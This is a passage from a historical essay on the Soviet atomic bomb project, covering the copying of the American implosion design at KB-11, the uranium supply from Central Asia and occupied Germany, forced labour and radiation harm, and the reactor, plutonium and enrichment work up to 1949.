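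The shortage of plutonium was another argument for copying, because the first test would use up the country's only bomb. If, for example, a new design had an 80 percent chance of working the first time and the copy had a 95 percent chance, and making more plutonium after a failure took six months, the average delay would be about five weeks for the new design and nine days for the copy. That difference is small for a project lasting years, but the choice looked quite different to the designers, because the new design would give them a one-in-five chance of having to tell Beria that the bomb had failed to explode and the plutonium was gone.

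If the test had failed, Khariton told Higgins, "you can imagine what pleasures would have awaited us". Yet he also called Beria an excellent organizer and quite helpful. When a commission came to arrest one of Khariton's laboratory supervisors, Khariton telephoned Beria to say that the man was useful. Beria asked whether he was very useful. Khariton said yes, and Beria ordered the commission to leave the man alone. A scientist was safe for as long as Beria needed him. This gave the scientists a strong reason to avoid any risk with the first bomb, because a failure might have ruined them and a better design would have given them little extra protection.

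### KB-11 and its deadlines

The work required a place where hundreds of people could handle explosives without anyone noticing. The government chose Sarov, a town of about 3,000 people some 200 miles east of Moscow. It had a small armaments factory and a former monastery that had served as an orphanage and a prison camp. An NKVD detachment surrounded the area with barbed wire. Khariton arrived on 2 April 1946, a week before the decree that founded the design bureau, KB-11. Sarov then disappeared from Soviet maps, and the bureau later became known as Arzamas-16.

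On 21 June 1946 the Council of Ministers ordered KB-11 to develop two types of bomb. RDS-1 was to use plutonium and follow the American implosion design. The other, then called RDS-2, was to use uranium-235 in the simpler gun arrangement. The Council ordered both as a precaution because nobody could be sure whether the reactors or the enrichment plants would produce enough material first. The plutonium bomb had to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948 and the uranium bomb by 1 June 1948.

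KB-11 met neither date. In February 1948 the government extended the deadline for RDS-1 to March 1949, and the bureau missed that too. It gave up the uranium gun bomb in 1948 because this type uses uranium-235 inefficiently and the country had almost none. The bureau had many problems of its own with RDS-1, but the plutonium arrived last, in the summer of 1949.

No one seems to have been imprisoned for the delays, even though Beria ran the project. The physicists evidently had some leeway on deadlines but much less for mistakes, which helps explain why they checked the stolen design so thoroughly and changed so little of it.

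Only a test could prove that the bomb would explode. Senator Tom Connally told a closed session of Congress in October 1949 that the Russians "didn't know themselves that they had the bomb until it went off", as quoted by Schweber and colleagues. KB-11 tested the bomb on 29 August 1949 at a site in the steppe of Kazakhstan. To measure the damage, builders had dug tunnels at different depths, put up bridges, and set out aircraft and live animals at various distances. Khariton recalled that Beria kissed him and Kurchatov on the forehead when the bomb went off.

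### What the copy spared and what it did not

After the Soviet Union began to open its archives, former KGB officers claimed most of the credit for this success, and the physicists objected. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the idea that intelligence officers, rather than scientists, had produced the first Soviet bomb. According to the accompanying article, *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), they pointed to the research that Soviet physicists had done before 1941. That research shows that the physicists could understand the stolen papers, but judging how much they still had to do after receiving them requires examining the work itself.

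Copying the American bomb meant that KB-11 did not have to choose a design. Los Alamos had spent more than a year on a plutonium gun before its physicists gave it up in 1944 and reorganized the laboratory around implosion, which many of them had thought unlikely to work. Khariton's team could begin with implosion and knew from August 1945 that it worked. When a calculation or an experiment went badly, they could assume they had made a mistake and keep trying, whereas the Americans had often had to ask whether the whole idea was wrong.

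Alexei Kojevnikov, a historian of Soviet physics, argues in *Stalin's Great Science* (2004) that the intelligence helped mainly by letting Khariton avoid dangerous experiments to find the critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. Los Alamos did many such experiments. They brought material very close to the point at which a chain reaction starts, and a slip could release a lethal burst of radiation. Accidents of this kind killed Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946. The Soviet physicists had the American results and did not need to repeat the whole series, though Flyorov still made some risky measurements on the plutonium for the first bomb in 1949.

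The order of the work supports Kojevnikov's point. KB-11 could do most of its calculations and explosive tests while other people were still building reactors. Experiments on the critical mass of plutonium need a large amount of plutonium, so they could not begin until nearly everything else was finished. Each week spent on them would have delayed the test by about a week. Saving a little time at this stage could therefore bring the bomb forward by more than saving much more time in 1946.

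KB-11 had a drawing of the American device but no finished parts. American factories had made the device from American materials, with equipment that the Soviet Union often lacked, so the bureau's engineers had to find Soviet suppliers, develop their own production methods and test each component, first alone and then together with the others. They could learn from the stolen papers what a part had to do, but the papers were less helpful when a batch from a Soviet factory didn't work.

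The design also did nothing to increase the supply of material. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, names the uranium shortage, the state of heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy as the factors that slowed the program most. He adds that Stalin could force industry to move faster at the expense of the population but could not do the same with physics. Espionage was useful partly because it helped with the physics.

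### Whether checking used up the saving

Gordin doubts that the stolen papers saved as much time as people think. He told the Carnegie Council that the information was incomplete, often out of date, and needed translating from English. Beria did not trust it, so he had every piece checked two or three times and set up parallel laboratories to do this. The vetting became an enormous part of the project's work. If the physicists had to derive and measure everything again, they were doing much of what they would have done without any spies, and the checking used up a good part of the time the papers had saved.

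Khariton's recollections partly support him. Khariton said that his team "had to repeat all the work done by the Americans". But he can hardly have meant this literally, because that work included all the approaches that had failed.

The main reply to Gordin is that checking a design is easier than inventing one, because inventing also means exploring approaches that fail. KB-11 had to do the calculations for one bomb, while Los Alamos had to do them for several and then choose among them. A team checking a design also knows when it has finished, which is seldom true of a team looking for a new one.

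The reply is convincing for decisions and calculations, but less so for measurements. Measuring a property of uranium takes about as long whether or not a spy has already reported the answer, particularly if the people in the laboratory do not know about the report. Soviet secrecy therefore made checking slower than it had to be. The physicists could have saved time by telling more of their colleagues which results they expected, but that would have weakened the checks and increased the risk of exposing the agents.

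Gordin's argument also depends on how much the papers contained. He told the Carnegie Council that Fuchs and Hall had conveyed the basic idea of implosion, without scales or formulas, and that the Soviet physicists had to work out the rest. Khariton, who had the papers on his desk, remembered considerably more, telling Higgins, "We had a copy of their bomb." His version fits better with the detailed description that Fuchs delivered in June 1945. It also fits historian Ethan Pollock's comment in the 2011 discussion that the Soviet side had no blueprint, since a good sketch without the calculations falls short of one. If the material had been as thin as Gordin says, KB-11 would have had to invent a great deal and could not have spent so much of its time checking.

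Timing is the more serious problem for his argument. The parallel laboratories cost money and tied up scarce physicists, but they worked while miners looked for uranium and builders put up the reactor. Checking could delay the test only if the design was still unfinished when the plutonium arrived. By the summer of 1949 KB-11 was ready, or very nearly. So the checking probably took a lot of effort but did not delay the test much.

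### RDS-2, the bomb that had to wait

Copying the American design frustrated some of the physicists because they could not use their own ideas, according to Istvan Hargittai, a chemist who writes about the history of science. By 1949 a small group at KB-11 that included Zeldovich had worked out a better implosion bomb. It took the name RDS-2, which had belonged to the abandoned gun-type uranium bomb. KB-11 tested it on 24 September 1951, and Khariton described it as much smaller and more powerful than the American bomb.

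Khariton probably did not mean this bomb when he said that his team was working on its own design in 1945. Before the spies' reports on implosion arrived, Soviet physicists had been thinking about a gun design, and they had neither the equipment nor the experimental results to design an advanced implosion bomb. They acquired both at KB-11, largely by checking and building RDS-1. Khariton and his colleagues had put aside an early, untested idea in 1945. The bomb that had to wait in 1949 was a much more mature design, made by people who had learned bomb design by working on the American one.

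Checking the stolen design seems less wasteful given that it helped the Soviet physicists understand the bomb. An engineer who copies a drawing without understanding it can reproduce the object, but he does not know which features are essential and which exist only because the original designers were in a hurry. The Soviet physicists had calculated and tested the American bomb piece by piece, so they knew what they could safely change. RDS-2 followed only two years after RDS-1, which suggests that they could have designed a bomb without the spies, though it does not show how long they would have taken.

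Postponing the better design also meant that the first Soviet weapons were copies of a bomb KB-11 already knew how to improve. Khariton suggested to Higgins that the Soviet Union had no weapons between the two tests because plutonium was so scarce, but production figures that have since come out show that it had completed five RDS-1 bombs by March 1950 and had 29 in its stockpile by 1951.

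## Finding enough uranium

The plutonium for these bombs was made from uranium, and a graphite reactor needs a great deal of uranium to run. F-1, the experimental reactor in Moscow, held 34.8 tons of uranium metal and 12.9 tons of uranium dioxide, according to Chernyshev, which comes to about 46 tons of uranium. The first production reactor, reactor A, took another 150 tons. Oleynikov (2000) reports in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* that Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945.

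Stolen papers could do little to close this gap. They helped Kurchatov work out how much uranium he needed, but he could not learn from American reports where to dig in Central Asia. He also could not have copied a graphite reactor that needed much less uranium. Enrico Fermi's first reactor in Chicago used about 40 tons of uranium in metal and oxides, nearly as much as Kurchatov's F-1. Shamberg writes that Fermi's reactor needed only six tons of uranium blocks and that F-1 needed six to eight times as much, but this comparison leaves out the 40 tons of uranium oxides that Chernyshev lists alongside Fermi's metal.

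A heavy-water reactor would have needed 10 to 15 times less uranium. Kurchatov had known of this option since 1940, without help from spies, but Soviet engineers did not finish even an experimental heavy-water reactor until April 1949.

### Poor ore in Central Asia

Almost all the uranium ore that Soviet geologists knew about lay around the Fergana Valley, in what are now Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan. People had mined the ore since 1908 for its radium, which doctors and scientists wanted, and had treated the uranium as waste. The oldest mine, Tiuia-Muiun, produced 5,000 tons of ore between 1923 and 1936 and closed when the miners hit groundwater.

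Geologists found a second deposit, Taboshar, by tracing the origin of a highly radioactive rock they had noticed in a museum collection in 1925. A history of the country's uranium supply by the Soviet specialists Laverov, Velichkin and colleagues (1991) lists two more prewar discoveries, Adrasman in 1934 and Maylis in 1940. Taboshar remained the richest known Soviet source for decades, though its ore was poor.

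Because the ore was poor, miners had to dig up a lot of it. If the ore contained 0.2 percent uranium oxide, the 46 tons of uranium in F-1 would take about 27,000 tons of ore, even if the mill lost nothing. That is more than five times what Tiuia-Muiun produced in thirteen years.

The Soviet system had also made prospecting harder. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes how the Bolsheviks ended private mining and left the search for radioactive ore to scientists, who had to beg the state for money. Officials wanted to see a practical use for uranium before they paid for mines, but the scientists needed uranium to find one. By the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tons. In 1941 the government downgraded the Taboshar mine, a decision that Vladimir Vernadsky, the geochemist who had founded the Radium Institute, called "unintentional sabotage".

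On 27 November 1942, two months after it restarted the research, the State Defense Committee ordered uranium mining to resume. Geologists searched for new deposits in 1943 and 1944 and found none. Mellor calls this search large-scale, while Shamberg says very little prospecting took place. The state of the mines fits Shamberg's view better. In April 1945 the mines had 565 workers, including the builders, and no roads. Donkeys and sometimes camels carried ore down from the Pamir Mountains.

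Chernyshev puts Soviet uranium output at two tons in 1944 and seven in 1945. Other published figures give 14.6 tons for 1945. Even at the higher rate, the mines would have needed three years to fill F-1 and thirteen to fill both reactors.

### The Western attempt to corner uranium

The Soviet Union could not make up the shortage by buying uranium abroad. The United States had started buying early, with the help of Edgar Sengier, the Belgian businessman whose company mined uranium in the Congo. In 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up ore worldwide. Ore from the Congo and Canada yielded a ton of uranium from every 50 to 100 tons, making it several times richer than most of the ore Soviet miners were digging.

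On 3 December 1945, Groves, who chaired the Trust, sent its results in a letter to the head of the Combined Policy Committee, to which the Trust reported. He estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output at the time. Of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop, 60 percent lay in South Africa, then part of the British Empire, and 40 percent in Sweden.

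In 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered uranium compounds under Lend-Lease, the American program of aid to allies. Officials at first refused, but Groves had the order approved because a refusal would have shown Moscow that uranium was important. He also hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. Oleynikov puts the deliveries that year at 10 kilograms of metal and 300 kilograms of compounds, less than one percent of what F-1 would need.

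The 97 percent was a share of existing production, so it excluded ore that nobody was mining yet. American analysts knew of the old mines at Joachimsthal (Jáchymov) in Czechoslovakia, whose ore had supplied Marie Curie with radium. These mines had produced 15 to 20 tons of uranium oxide a year before the war, and the analysts thought that output could not grow much. They were wrong, and the Trust could not bid for the deposits in Saxony once the Red Army had occupied the region.

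### The search in Germany

Germany had a large stock of uranium in 1945, much of it from the Congo by way of Belgium, which the German army had occupied in 1940. According to Shamberg, both the Soviet Union and its Western allies sent specialists to recover uranium from the parts of Germany they occupied.

Beria proposed sending Soviet search teams to Germany on 23 March 1945, at a meeting in Stalin's office. He put his deputy, Avraamy Zavenyagin, in charge. About 40 Soviet atomic scientists eventually went. Kurchatov's whole laboratory had fewer than 100 staff at the time, and Oleynikov thinks work in Moscow must have almost stopped for two months. The main group landed in Berlin on 3 May. Khariton and Kikoin arrived dressed as NKVD colonels.

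According to Oleynikov, American aircraft had heavily bombed the Auer company's uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, but one Soviet team still found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide there. Unaware of this, Khariton and Kikoin began their own search. At a Berlin factory that had made gas masks, a bookkeeper pointed them to a small building where someone had been experimenting with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of uranium, but the two physicists could not work out where it had gone.

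In Potsdam, Khariton and Kikoin learned the name of the man who had run the company's Belgian office, and Soviet military counterintelligence arrested him. He admitted that the uranium existed but would not tell the physicists where it was. They handed him back to be questioned overnight, and by morning he had named a town, Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns called Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The physicists visited nine before they reached Neustadt am Glewe, where a tannery had a warehouse full of barrels of lead for treating hides. The chief engineer mentioned that the barrels alongside held goods left by another company. The goods were more than 100 tons of uranium oxide.

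Published totals for the German uranium range from 100 tons to more than 300, partly because they cover different things. Shamberg's "some 100 tons" and the 100 tons that Chernyshev attributes to Khariton could refer to the tannery find alone. Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the mission had brought back 300 tons of oxide and other compounds. Chernyshev gives the same figure for compounds, from which factories could extract 150 to 200 tons of metal, and adds 35 tons that were already metal. The higher total is more reliable because Kurchatov recorded it soon afterward, when he was planning reactors that would use the uranium. Chernyshev's figures add up to 185 to 235 tons of usable metal, compared with the 196 tons of uranium that F-1 and reactor A held together.

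Historians often repeat Kurchatov's remark that this uranium saved a year. Oleynikov took it from Drovenikov and Romanov's paper on the 1945 trip, in the proceedings of a 1996 conference, and their source was Khariton. Chernyshev also traces the remark to Khariton, but in his version Kurchatov said the uranium brought the reactor forward by "several years". Both versions depend on Khariton's memory of a conversation. In his own 1946 report, Kurchatov gave no length of time, but wrote that the find had "substantially changed the situation" for the graphite reactor and all the other uranium installations.

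### The mines and the people who worked them

The German stock could fill two reactors once. To keep them running and build more, the Soviet Union needed mines, and it found the best ones in the countries its army had occupied. The published figures, in tons of uranium, show how quickly they grew:

| Year | USSR | Germany | Czechoslovakia | Bulgaria | Poland | Total | Soviet share | Total since 1945 |
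|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 14.6 | | | | | 14.6 | 100% | 14.6 |
| 1946 | 50.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 26.6 | | 109.6 | 46% | 124.2 |
| 1947 | 129.3 | 150.0 | 49.1 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 338.3 | 38% | 462.5 |
| 1948 | 182.5 | 321.2 | 103.2 | 18.2 | 9.3 | 634.4 | 29% | 1,096.9 |
| 1949 | 278.6 | 767.8 | 147.3 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 1,267.3 | 22% | 2,364.2 |
| 1950 | 416.9 | 1,224.0 | 281.4 | 70.9 | 63.6 | 2,056.8 | 20% | 4,421.0 |

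Through 1948 the mines produced about 1,097 tons, of which 376 tons (34 percent) came from the Soviet Union. In 1949 they produced about 1,267 tons, 22 percent of it Soviet. Chernyshev calculates from other records that about 73 percent of the uranium the Soviet Union had mined and accumulated by 1949 came from abroad. The table gives 72 percent for the same period, so the two sets of figures agree well, although they differ over 1945.

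Bulgaria was the largest foreign supplier in 1946, but from 1947 Saxony was far ahead of the others. That year the Soviet government put its mines there under a company it called Wismut, German for bismuth, to hide what they produced. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said the Soviet Union was exhausting its deposits in Saxony and Czechoslovakia very rapidly, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Output rose by 59 percent in Germany and 91 percent in Czechoslovakia in 1950. Wismut kept mining until 1990.

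To grow this quickly, Wismut needed tens of thousands of workers. In the first years German labor offices conscripted many of them, and later the company attracted others with high wages and extra food. The early miners drilled dry, which raised a lot of dust, and their tunnels were poorly ventilated. They breathed in fine rock particles and radon, a radioactive gas that uranium ore gives off. Thousands later fell ill with lung cancer or silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. In Czechoslovakia the authorities used German prisoners of war in the mines and then, after the communists took power in 1948, large numbers of political prisoners.

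Uranium mining in Soviet Central Asia also relied on forced labor. In December 1944 the State Defense Committee transferred uranium mining from the ministry for non-ferrous metals to the NKVD, which sent prisoners to mines and mills that had employed ordinary workers. Late in 1945 the NKVD formed three contingents to build new mines, mostly convicts and "special settlers", people the state had deported from their homes. Combine No. 6, founded in May 1945, ran the mines and processed their ore.

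Soviet uranium output rose more than twelvefold between 1945 and 1948. But prisoners could only dig more ore from the deposits geologists had already found, and the leadership blamed the geologists for not finding better ones.

### The geologists accused of hiding ore

After Hiroshima, the Soviet government mounted a huge search for uranium, ordering out 270 field parties for 1946. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had already asked schoolchildren, hunters and fishermen to help look for ores, and the project also recruited mountain climbers. The Council of Ministers still judged the results of 1946 and 1947 unsatisfactory.

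In 1947 a *Pravda* correspondent named Shestakova found discarded rock collections in the backyard of a museum in the Siberian town of Minusinsk. One specimen was labeled as limestone from an old copper mine, and a mineralogist in Moscow found that it contained 1.5 percent uranium. Museum specimens could lead geologists to ore, as one had at Taboshar. But Shestakova concluded from hers that geologists were hiding deposits, and wrote to Beria and Stalin to say so.

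The Politburo discussed her report on 30 March 1949, and the arrests of leading geologists began in earnest the next day. The police arrested professors in Tomsk, officials of the Ministry of Geology, and Iosif Grigoriev, the director of the Academy's Institute of Geological Sciences. Grigoriev had objected to opening mines before anyone had explored the sites properly. Yakov Edelstein, who was also arrested, had said publicly that Siberia had no uranium. The minister of geology had a heart attack after a conversation with Stalin and lost his post.

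Interrogators used physical and psychological pressure, and nearly all the prisoners signed confessions. In October 1950 a security ministry board sentenced them in their absence to 10 to 25 years in the camps. The authorities dropped the case in March 1954 for lack of evidence and cleared everyone.

Later memoirs describe a few deposits that geologists misjudged or concealed. Edelstein was wrong about Siberia, where others found a large deposit in 1963 that Mellor considers the first rich and secure source on Soviet soil. But being wrong about a region is not sabotage, and poor ore is enough to explain the disappointing results.

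The arrests also came too late to help the first bomb. By March 1949 reactor A had been running for nine months, and foreign mines were producing more uranium than the reactors had needed to start. Soviet leaders still had reason to want ore at home, since the mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia were close to the front line of a possible war, but imprisoning experienced geologists was unlikely to help them find it.

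### When the German stock mattered

The factories had to prepare about 46 tons of uranium for F-1 during 1946. Soviet mines had produced less than a third of that by the end of 1945, so the reactor could not have started when it did without the German stock. The stock also meant that when the government chose a site for the plutonium works in December 1945, it already had uranium for the first reactors and could plan without relying on mines that had barely opened.

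The German uranium was useful but less critical for reactor A, which did not start until June 1948. By the end of 1947 the mines had produced 462 tons, more than twice what the two reactors held combined. In 1949 the mines produced about as much every two months as the usable German stock.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the delay without the German uranium. If each year's output arrived at a steady rate, all the mines together would have reached 46 tons in April 1946 and 196 tons in March 1947. Some of the German uranium was in a working reactor about a year after it reached the Soviet Union. If newly mined uranium also took a year, F-1 could have started in April 1947, four months late, and the fuel for reactor A would have been ready in March 1948, three months early.

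The true dates would have been somewhat later, because output rose during each year and mills lose some uranium. Reactor A might also have had to wait for lessons from F-1. A saving of a year on F-1 is therefore at the high end of what the table supports, and "several years" is far more than it supports.

The same method suggests that, without the German stock or the foreign mines, F-1 would have started up in August 1947 and reactor A in January 1949, about seven months late. The buildup of an arsenal would have slowed much more, because four-fifths of the uranium mined in 1949 and 1950 came from abroad.

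Occupied territory did far more than espionage to end the shortage. The search in Germany involved some detective work, but it succeeded because the Red Army controlled the area. Khariton and Kikoin could read a company's records, have its manager arrested and empty a warehouse, while Soviet spies could do nothing like this in the Congo. By Chernyshev's figures, the Soviet Union obtained 86 percent as much natural uranium as the United States in 1949, less than four years after Groves reported control of 97 percent of the world's output.

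## Making uranium metal, reactors and plutonium

The uranium from Germany and the new mines arrived as ore, concentrate or impure oxide. Factories had to purify it and turn most of it into metal before it could fuel a reactor. Chemists then had to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and metallurgists had to turn the plutonium into metal.

By July 1943 Kurchatov had American reports on nearly all of these steps. Of the 237 reports that Kurchatov assessed, Shamberg counts 55 on the chemistry of uranium, including the production of pure metal. Another 29 covered graphite reactors, 32 covered heavy water, and 14 covered plutonium and the neighboring element neptunium. Only ten dealt with a bomb. Even with these reports, Soviet metallurgists did not make their first piece of plutonium metal until almost six years later.

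### Pure uranium metal

Some elements absorb neutrons so readily that a trace of them can stop a chain reaction. Boron is one of the worst, and it is present in enamel, graphite and other materials that metal factories use.

Kurchatov set the purity requirements for uranium metal in November 1944, and the State Institute of Rare Metals produced an ingot of just over a kilogram the next month. The F-1 reactor needed almost 35 tons. The job of making the metal went to Plant No. 12, a former munitions factory at Elektrostal, east of Moscow, where a German, Nikolaus Riehl, was the main adviser.

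Riehl had been the chief scientist at Auer, the company whose uranium oxide a Soviet team found at Oranienburg. In May 1945 Flyorov and another physicist, Lev Artsimovich, posing as NKVD colonels, tracked him down in a village west of Berlin. They asked him to come to the city for a few days, but he did not get home for ten years. Riehl, a native of St. Petersburg, spoke fluent Russian and had practical experience that few people outside the United States could match. According to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a history written for the CIA, German scientists had learned to make and cast uranium metal during the war.

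His group included only 14 German specialists. Most of their equipment came from Auer and other German firms. Oleynikov repeats Riehl's story that Zavenyagin, Beria's deputy, asked the workmen on a visit where each piece of equipment had come from and was always told Germany, and that when a rat ran by he said, "That clearly is ours." Some of the equipment went missing on the way. Zavenyagin traced a lost vacuum furnace to Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and had a cargo plane fetch it.

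The process the Germans brought with them was too slow and did not make pure enough metal. In a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, Riehl found a better way to purify uranium, and two of his colleagues had the method ready by June 1946. A Soviet scientist then suggested making the metal from a different uranium compound. Riehl assumed this idea came from spies, but other accounts trace it to experiments at the State Institute of Rare Metals in 1944. This makes it hard to credit the metal to any one kind of help.

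By mid-1946 the plant was making a ton of metal a month, according to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957). At that rate, making the fuel for F-1 would have taken nearly three years, so output must have risen steeply in the second half of the year. Shamberg reports that Soviet specialists were proud of solving the problem in six months, compared with 23 months in the United States. The comparison overstates their achievement, because they could learn from Riehl and the Smyth Report and the Americans could not.

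In November 1946, as Kurchatov's team was about to assemble F-1, the plant found nearly 100 times the permitted amount of boron in its uranium. Investigators blamed a bad batch of graphite from a Moscow factory. Riehl thought the boron came from a shed where Auer had stored its uranium oxide. The shed had once held boric acid, and the NKVD had collected the oxide so thoroughly that it also swept up dirt from the floor. The chemists could not have learned about either the graphite or the shed from American documents.

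### Graphite and F-1

F-1 also needed more than 400 tons of graphite, far purer than anything Soviet industry made. The Moscow Electrode Plant had to change its process and replace all its equipment. It had a suitable method by August 1945. According to Chernyshev, the finished graphite contained a quarter to a third of the boron the specification allowed.

Intelligence helped here mainly by showing that the effort was worthwhile. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was less pure than he thought, and his discouraging result helped turn the German project toward heavy water. Kurchatov was much less likely to make this mistake because he knew that a graphite reactor had worked in Chicago. If his own graphite absorbed too many neutrons, he could attribute the problem to impurities left by the factory.

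When F-1 started in December 1946, it held more than 30,000 pieces of uranium. It had no proper cooling system and could run at high power only in short bursts, so it could not make plutonium in bulk. But engineers used it to settle the size and operating limits of the production reactor, and chemists in Moscow used its uranium to practice extracting plutonium, a few milligrams at a time.

### Reactor A and its breakdowns

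Nikolai Dollezhal, who designed machinery for the chemical industry, began work on the production reactor in March 1946, nine months before F-1 ran. Soviet intelligence had supplied American reactor drawings, but he did not simply copy them. He made the fuel channels vertical, whereas those in the American reactors at Hanford were horizontal.

Reactor A stood near Kyshtym in the Urals, at a complex later named Mayak. Oleynikov dates its start to 10 June 1948 and Chernyshev to 19 June, probably because they count different stages of the start-up. The reactor reached its full power of 100 megawatts on 22 June.

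The reactor then broke down repeatedly. Fuel jammed in the channels, and the aluminum tubes lining them corroded and leaked. In January 1949 the managers shut the reactor down for major repairs. To replace the tubes, workers had to remove the uranium, which was by then intensely radioactive, and Kurchatov himself helped inspect the pieces. The reactor restarted at the end of March and ran until 1987.

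The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) says the reactor was working satisfactorily by the fall of 1948, which is hard to reconcile with such a long shutdown a few months later. The reactor lost two to three months of production during the repairs. This probably delayed the bomb by less than that, because chemists could meanwhile process the uranium that had been in the reactor in 1948.

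### Extracting the plutonium

A ton of uranium from the reactor yielded only about 100 grams of plutonium, and processing it took more than 25 tons of acids and other chemicals.

Khlopin's Radium Institute developed the method for separating plutonium, but its chemists had never worked with the metal on anything like a factory scale. Chernyshev puts the factory's scale at ten billion times that of the cyclotron experiments in which Soviet scientists had first made plutonium. Spies had reported some of plutonium's properties, and the Smyth Report confirmed that the Americans had separated it industrially. Khlopin nevertheless chose a different chemical process from the one used at Hanford.

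Workers started building the separation plant in December 1946. It received its first irradiated uranium on 22 December 1948 and delivered its first product in February 1949. Metallurgists under Andrei Bochvar made the first piece of plutonium metal, weighing 8.7 grams, on 14 April. By early August they had finished the plutonium parts for RDS-1.

Russia has never declared how much plutonium the Soviet Union made for weapons (Diakov, 2011, *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*). Chernyshev puts Soviet production at 19 kilograms by the end of 1949, when the United States had made about 950 kilograms.

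The two countries took almost the same time to get from a first reactor to a first test:

| Stage | United States | Months since first reactor | Soviet Union | Months since first reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | 0 | December 1946 | 0 |
| First large production reactor | September 1944 | 21 | June 1948 | 18 |
| First plutonium from the full-scale separation plant | February 1945 | 26 | February 1949 | 26 |
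| First test | July 1945 | 31 | August 1949 | 32 |

Even with stolen documents, the Soviet Union took at least as long as the United States had to make uranium metal, build reactors and produce plutonium, though it might have taken longer without them. The Americans had richer industry and, from late 1943, a medium-sized reactor at Oak Ridge that gave them grams of plutonium to practice on. Soviet chemists had to go straight from milligrams to a full-sized plant. Even so, the dates suggest that the documents saved more time in choosing what to build than in building it.

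### Builders, prisoners and radiation

About 45,000 people built the plutonium complex and its town in 1947 and 1948, and Shamberg writes that most of them were prisoners. Another 7,000 prisoners worked on the uranium enrichment plant farther north. Builders there slept about 150 to a barracks and did nearly everything by hand, because most of the machinery did not arrive until 1948 and 1949. A prisoner who exceeded his daily quota by enough could count the day as three days of his sentence.

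The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes secret camps the government created for the atomic project. Some of the project's prisoners had survived German captivity. The article also says that most of the Soviet prisoners of war and civilians who returned from Germany went to labor camps, mainly these. That is very unlikely, since more than seven million people returned, far more than the atomic sites could have used.

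Chernyshev's total of 63,208 people working on the project in 1951 probably leaves out most of this labor. The uranium mines and mills in Central Asia alone employed more than 18,000 people by 1950, and the Elektrostal plant nearly 10,000. A total in rubles would be an even poorer guide to the cost, because the state set the prices and forced prisoners to do much of the work. The state could also be generous, and in March 1946 it promised a million rubles to whoever led the development of an industrial method for making plutonium.

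Accidents endangered plant workers from the first day of operation, according to the historian Kate Brown, who writes that managers saved money on training, safety and radiation monitoring. Security officials made workers memorize complicated blueprints and procedures but kept them ignorant of how the materials could harm them.

Chernyshev writes that hundreds of people received radiation doses of around 1,000 roentgens, and that half of them were girls and young women. Such a dose is almost always fatal if received all at once, so most of these people must have accumulated it over months or years. An American radiation worker today is allowed about five a year, and at that rate would need two centuries to reach the same total. The complex also put people living nearby at risk by dumping radioactive waste into local waters from 1948, according to *Mayak Production Association*, a profile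 by NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

The program gained some of its speed by exposing these people to harmful levels of radiation. The repairs to reactor A would almost certainly have taken longer under stricter limits.

### Why enrichment came late

Soviet spies had described gaseous diffusion in 1941 and electromagnetic separation in 1944, but the Soviet Union still had no enriched uranium for a bomb when it tested RDS-1.

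One reason was that the project's technical council decided in September 1945 that plutonium from graphite reactors mattered most. The other was that the equipment was hard to manufacture. The first diffusion plant, D-1, had more than 6,000 machines, and the gas had to pass through them in sequence. Even if each machine ran for 1,000 days between failures, which would be very good for a new machine, about six would break down every day.

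D-1's machines were much less reliable. When the first sections started up in 1948, hardly any enriched gas reached the far end. Factories had made the compressor bearings so precisely that the metal had no room to expand as it warmed up, and the bearings soon failed. Moist air leaked in and reacted with the uranium gas, leaving powder inside the equipment. The engineers eventually replaced nearly 5,000 leaky compressors. About a tenth of the pores in the barriers were also too large to separate anything.

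Beria visited the plant and listened to Kikoin and his colleagues explain their difficulties. He told them that the country had given them everything they asked for, and that they had three months to finish. If they failed, they should "prepare rusks", the dried bread that people took to prison. He also sent for leading chemists, and their advice probably helped more than the threat did.

In November 1949 D-1 produced uranium containing 75 percent uranium-235, but the bomb designers wanted more than 90 percent. Artsimovich's electromagnetic equipment enriched D-1's product the rest of the way. By 1950 the diffusion plant could reach 90 percent on its own.

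The electromagnetic method was too slow to do all the enrichment. In 1946 a pilot machine produced at most five milligrams of uranium-235 an hour, and the planned factory was supposed to make 150 grams a day, 1,250 times the pilot machine's rate. The government ordered the factory in June 1947 and got it late in 1950. Its main magnet weighed 6,000 tons. The first Soviet bomb to use enriched uranium was RDS-3, tested in 1951. It was the third Soviet bomb, after RDS-2, although Shamberg calls it the second.

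Britain's experience supports the view that manufacturing was the main obstacle. British scientists had favored diffusion in 1941 and had worked on the American plant, so they knew at least as much as the Soviet spies among them. Yet according to Shamberg, Britain did not master the method until 1956, seven years after the Soviet Union.

### The German institutes on the Black Sea

The Soviet government put most of its German enrichment specialists in two former sanatoriums near Sukhumi, in Georgia. The inventor Manfred von Ardenne ran one institute, and Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, ran the other. Estimates of the number of German specialists in the whole atomic project range from about 200 to 400, probably because some include prisoners of war. These specialists were part of a larger transfer of about 3,000 German experts in all fields, according to the historian Christoph Mick's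 *Serving Two Dictators*.

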